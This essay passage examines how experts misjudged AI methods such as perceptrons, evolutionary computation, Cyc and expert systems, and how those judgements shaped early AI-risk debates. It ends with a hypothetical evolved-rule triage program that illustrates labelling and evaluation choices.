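The conclusion is also ambiguous. If it means that X will probably work, one case is not enough to support it, because one case doesn't establish how often experts misjudge a method. If it means that somebody should keep working on X, it is easier to accept, but it then applies to every method that experts have ever dismissed, and nobody can pay for them all. Supporters of X need more evidence to single it out, such as a figure for how often dismissed methods recover, or a feature that X shares with neural networks and most failures lack.

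### Other methods, other outcomes

In his 1961 survey, Minsky doubted that networks like Rosenblatt's could recognise figures made of two parts. He was just as critical of a method used by Richard Friedberg of IBM, who had made a computer alter short programs at random and favour the alterations that helped. According to Minsky, it learned some extremely simple tasks but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Of the two methods he dismissed, neural networks now dominate AI, while evolutionary computation has remained a specialty, though it may yet recover. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve kept the program changes that worked best, but it used language models, which are neural networks, to suggest the changes instead of making them at random as Friedberg had.

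Experts also embraced methods that disappointed them. Lenat estimated that putting an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge into Cyc by hand would take about 2,000 years of human work, according to Communications of the ACM. He expected Cyc to then know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. It never reached that point, partly because nobody could build a single consistent collection of knowledge.

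Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, aimed to build parallel computers that would reason with logic and converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind the first expert systems, presented it to Americans as a grave economic threat and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain, Europe and the United States started their own research programmes. The Japanese researchers built parallel logic machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the logic machines. Neural networks made it possible for computers to converse in ordinary language thirty years after the project ended.

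In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to lead to a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech into another language. Neural networks can now recognise faces and translate speech, so the article was partly right about what they would do over the next sixty years, though it was badly wrong about Rosenblatt's own machines.

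### What a fair count would need

The argument from neural networks suffers from survivorship bias because it relies on a case that lasted long enough for people to remember it.

| Experts' judgement | Became important | Faded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embraced | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Dismissed | 5 | 155 | 160 |

The experts were good judges, even though they dismissed a quarter of the 20 methods that became important. Only 5 of the 160 methods they dismissed became important (3 per cent), compared with about 38 per cent of those they embraced. A historian who studies only the important methods will get that quarter right, but will not see the 155 dismissed methods that faded.

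Nobody has the real numbers. To get them, a researcher would have to start from a list made at the time, such as every method in one year's conference proceedings, instead of a later history. *Implications for AI Research* (Ted Senator, 2026) did something similar with the titles of papers at the conferences of AAAI, the main American AI society. Eight titles in 1980 mentioned experts or expert systems. By 1990 the favourite topic was case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. A list made in 1990 would include that method, but a popular history of AI would probably leave it out. Titles measure attention, not success, so the researcher would also have to set a date for judging success and define what it means, because a method like Widrow's LMS rule failed as a route to AI but was a great success in modems.

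The researcher would also have to write down what the experts had claimed and find comparable methods outside AI. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, both led to impressive prototypes and Turing Awards, and university start-ups sold both. Their beginnings were hard to tell apart, but databases became a basic part of corporate computing while the market for expert systems collapsed.

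In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous essayist gwern describes a feature that might set neural networks apart from other dismissed methods. A method that learns nearly everything from data compares worst with its rivals when data and computing power are scarce, because researchers can easily improve those rivals by building in what they already know. The general method therefore gets no funding, and its poor record becomes a reason to keep denying it funding. This ends only when computing is so cheap that people can afford many failed attempts without funding. Gwern wrote this in hindsight, having also ignored neural networks, and could not remember any performance graph that should have changed a reasonable person's mind.

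This "epistemic trap" is real, but supporters of any failing method can claim to be in it. Lenat also believed that his system, Cyc, would take off once it was large enough, but it grew enormously without any sign of doing so. Comparing results at several sizes is a useful check. If a method keeps improving each time people give it ten times as much computing, while its rivals level off, that is some evidence that it needs more computing. Gwern also argues that discovering backpropagation earlier would have made little difference. That is probably right about large systems, but the fastest computer of 1969 could have trained the digit reader of 1989, so somebody with access to that computer could have produced a small demonstration.

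A more modest lesson is to keep several approaches going without predicting which will win. VUB (2026), the Brussels university that announced Steels's book, describes AI as an ecosystem in which ideas disappear and sometimes become relevant again decades later. That is a good reason to fund a variety of approaches, but it doesn't show which abandoned ideas are worth reviving.

### When a judgement about method became a judgement about risk

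Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superhuman AI, complained in 2008 that people had marketed neural networks as a revolutionary idea for thirty years without producing general intelligence. He added that he was "no fan of neurons". Much of his complaint was about the marketing, and he accepted that backpropagation worked well on many practical problems. But he also thought people must understand intelligence before they can build it, according to a summary that MinibearRex, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, wrote of another of his 2008 posts.

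Yudkowsky's view of neural networks influenced his view of safety. In a chapter on AI risk published the same year, he wrote that users cannot tell how neural networks reach their decisions, and that this would not be easy to change. He wanted designs whose goals would reliably stay fixed as the system improved itself. In 2009 Shane Legg, who was about to co-found DeepMind, objected that Yudkowsky's institute seemed to be betting on a single, tightly constrained design. Legg wanted to back several teams and then make whichever design succeeded as safe as possible.

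An argument over a draft of the chapter shows how the label could cause confusion. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness and take it as their goal. Yudkowsky replied with a story, possibly invented, in which researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He warned that a superhuman machine trained on smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had confused feed-forward neural networks with reinforcement learning, which is only a framework for separating a machine's motives from its means.

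Hibbard was right about the terms, but the danger did not depend on them, since any system that learns its goal from examples may learn the wrong one. Calling the proposal a neural network made it easy for Yudkowsky to attack and for Hibbard to defend, but their argument over the label did not settle whether the machine would be safe.

Some people at the time did expect networks to succeed. In December, Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, guessed that within ten years "deep belief networks" and a few related methods would do the job of the brain's cortex in a general AI. He thought 2025 was the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with a 90 per cent range from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that "sceptics will deny that it's happened when it does", and in September 2026 people were arguing over whether it had happened. They used different definitions, so the argument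 is not evidence that either side was right.

Legg predicted the family of methods well, but not the specific methods within it. He named deep belief networks, temporal graphical models, liquid computation and slow feature analysis, but today's leading systems use none of these and are built on the transformer instead.

In the comments below his post, Legg wrote that most of the researchers he knew who worked towards general intelligence did not mention it in their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". This is only one person's account, but if it is accurate, anyone who judged the risk from published papers in 2009 would have underestimated how many people thought such machines were coming.

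In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone further than he had expected neural networks to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. But he still calls modern systems inscrutable. In his 2008 chapter, he had described a nightmare world full of powerful AI techniques that nobody could use to build safe AI. So he saw the danger despite the label, but his low opinion of neural networks gave him less reason to work on making them safe. Nobody can know how much an earlier start would have helped, because researchers in 2008 had nothing like today's systems to study.

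Method and risk are generally connected. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay, argues that seeing the brain as one general learning system, rather than a collection of specialised modules, leads to different expectations about how AGI will arrive and what safety problems it will bring.

### Do researchers think current methods are enough?

In March 2025 AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 25 experienced researchers, who also surveyed the community. Of the 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scientific American reports that the vast majority also said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and that most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary.

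These were informed people, and the panel included Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks and Wooldridge, who had admitted in 2022 that he had not anticipated what neural networks would do over the previous decade. But symbolic AI remained strong in AAAI long after it had weakened elsewhere, so AAAI members may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

Since the survey, models have progressed quickly in the length of the software tasks they can complete and in mathematics, where OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture. This counts against anyone who expected current methods to stall in 2025, but it does not answer the question the members were asked. OpenAI also translated that proof into a language that a symbolic program can check, and many models now write and run ordinary code. Supporters of symbolic AI can say that this is the heavy dose they called for, while their opponents can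 answer that the network found the proof and used the checker as a mathematician would. Both sides can claim to have been right because the question did not define "alone".

LeCun objects to language models for a different reason. He doubts that predicting text can teach a machine how the physical world works, though he has spent his career on neural networks and does not want to replace them with written rules. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, with the optic nerves carrying roughly 20 million bytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. That is about fifty times the text used to train a large language model, which he put at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

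LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but most of what the eye sends is repetition, and people who are blind from birth grow up intelligent with far less data. In an earlier interview, in 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could answer questions about this correctly.

LeCun also argued that errors accumulate. If each word a model writes has a chance *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent after 100 words and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. This argument holds only if the model can never recover from an error. A task that takes a person a day may require a model to write 100,000 words or more. To succeed half the time at that length without ever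 recovering, it would need an error rate of about seven in a million words. It is much more plausible that models correct some of their mistakes, as developers now train them to do. LeCun's broader claim about the physical world remains open. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds models of the world by other means.

Senator compares the current boom with the one in expert systems. He says a boom can end in disillusionment, when inflated hopes fail and people start avoiding the word "AI" in proposals; in realism, when the technology becomes a useful component of larger systems; or in explosion, when the hopes turn out to be justified. He thinks the expert systems boom ended in disillusionment and hopes that the one in language models will end in realism. One lesson he draws is that expert systems often did only a small part of a professional's job. Solving medical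 diagnosis, for example, did not help doctors much, because they spend little of their time on it.

Senator's paper appeared in January 2026, and the evidence since then is mixed. The results in mathematics look more like his explosion, while GPT-6 Astra's weak results on ordinary office tasks and the AI that ran a shop at a loss fit realism better. His historical analogy is weaker on technical matters. He lists the inability to learn among the chief faults of expert systems, but neural networks do learn. His summary of the 1960s also repeats the oversimplified story that Minsky and Papert's proof about exclusive-or led researchers to abandon perceptrons.

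### Better labels and their weaknesses

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI is climbing a single scale that includes humans. They expect machines to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. If they are right, no single word can describe what a system can do, and it makes sense to name its method and list its measured abilities separately. "A language model that solves most research-level mathematics problems and fails most office tasks" is a clumsy label, but a buyer would learn more from it than from "AI" or "AGI". However, tests cover only what somebody thought to measure, and people with an unfashionable method may not be able to afford many. Scores also depend on the surrounding software, as Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

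Developers and critics can also agree on criteria before a test. Hofstadter's 1979 guess about chess programs worked similarly, because he had written it down and could later see that he had been wrong. But a criterion fixed in advance can still be a bad one, and developers who know it can train for it. It helps to record both what counts as a pass and what passing would show.

A judgement about current results is harder to mistake for a permanent verdict if it is dated. Rich's statement that no attempt to train random networks had met with any success was a judgement about 1983, and four years later NETtalk was learning to pronounce English. Legg, who published his forecast at the end of each year, added in December 2011 that he expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. The closest match, DeepMind's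 Gato, came in 2022. It was a single network that captioned pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Because Legg gave a date, readers can tell that he was a couple of years too optimistic.

Minsky and Papert all but said that their case should be reopened if someone found a powerful way to train machines with several layers. When Werbos brought Minsky such a method in the early 1970s, Minsky thought it unpromising. A judgement should therefore name a result that would reopen it, and preferably someone other than its author to check for that result.

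Finally, legislators can base duties on what a system does, as laws increasingly do, so that less depends on whether its method counts as AI. This works well for a system with one purpose but less well for a general-purpose model, and it comes too late if a system is dangerous before anyone uses it.

### An example: evolved rules in a hospital

Suppose in 2032 a small company offers hospitals a program that picks out the emergency patients most likely to get worse. The company built it with evolutionary computation, Friedberg's old idea. Its computers started with thousands of random lists of rules. In each of a million rounds, they kept the lists that best matched past patients' records, then altered and combined them. The result is a list of 300 rules with no neural network.

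A hospital agrees to buy the program if it finds at least 85 per cent of the patients who get worse and raises no more false alarms than the nurses do. It tests the program on the records of 10,000 patients, of whom 500 got worse.

| | Patients who got worse and were found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 400 of 500 (80%) | 1,600 |
| Program | 450 of 500 (90%) | 950 |

The program passes easily. A doctor then looks at the children separately and finds that, of the 40 who got worse, the nurses had found 34 and the program only 20. Among adults who got worse, the program found 430 of 460, or 93 per cent. It was right to fix the criterion in advance, but the criterion was incomplete.

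| Labelling practice | Result | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" means the dominant method | Not AI, because it has no neural network | The hospital may skip the checks it runs on AI |
| "AI" means whatever still seems impressive | AI at first, ordinary software a few years later | Staff stop checking it once it is familiar |
| Experts were wrong about neural networks | A neglected method that may take over the field | Investors get excited, and the hospital learns nothing about its patients |
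| Method, measured abilities and date | Evolved rules; found 93% of adults and 50% of children in 2032 | The hospital uses it for adults and leaves children to the nurses |
| Duties follow the use | A triage tool, like any other | The company must test and monitor it whatever the method |

The program would probably count as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act, which lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The same 300 rules might fall outside the Act if a doctor had written them by hand, like the loan officer's rule.

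The method still matters after a system fails. An engineer could read the 300 rules and discover that several wait for a patient's blood pressure to drop, which tends to happen very late in sick children. If the company had used a neural network, the engineer would have needed further experiments to find the same fault.
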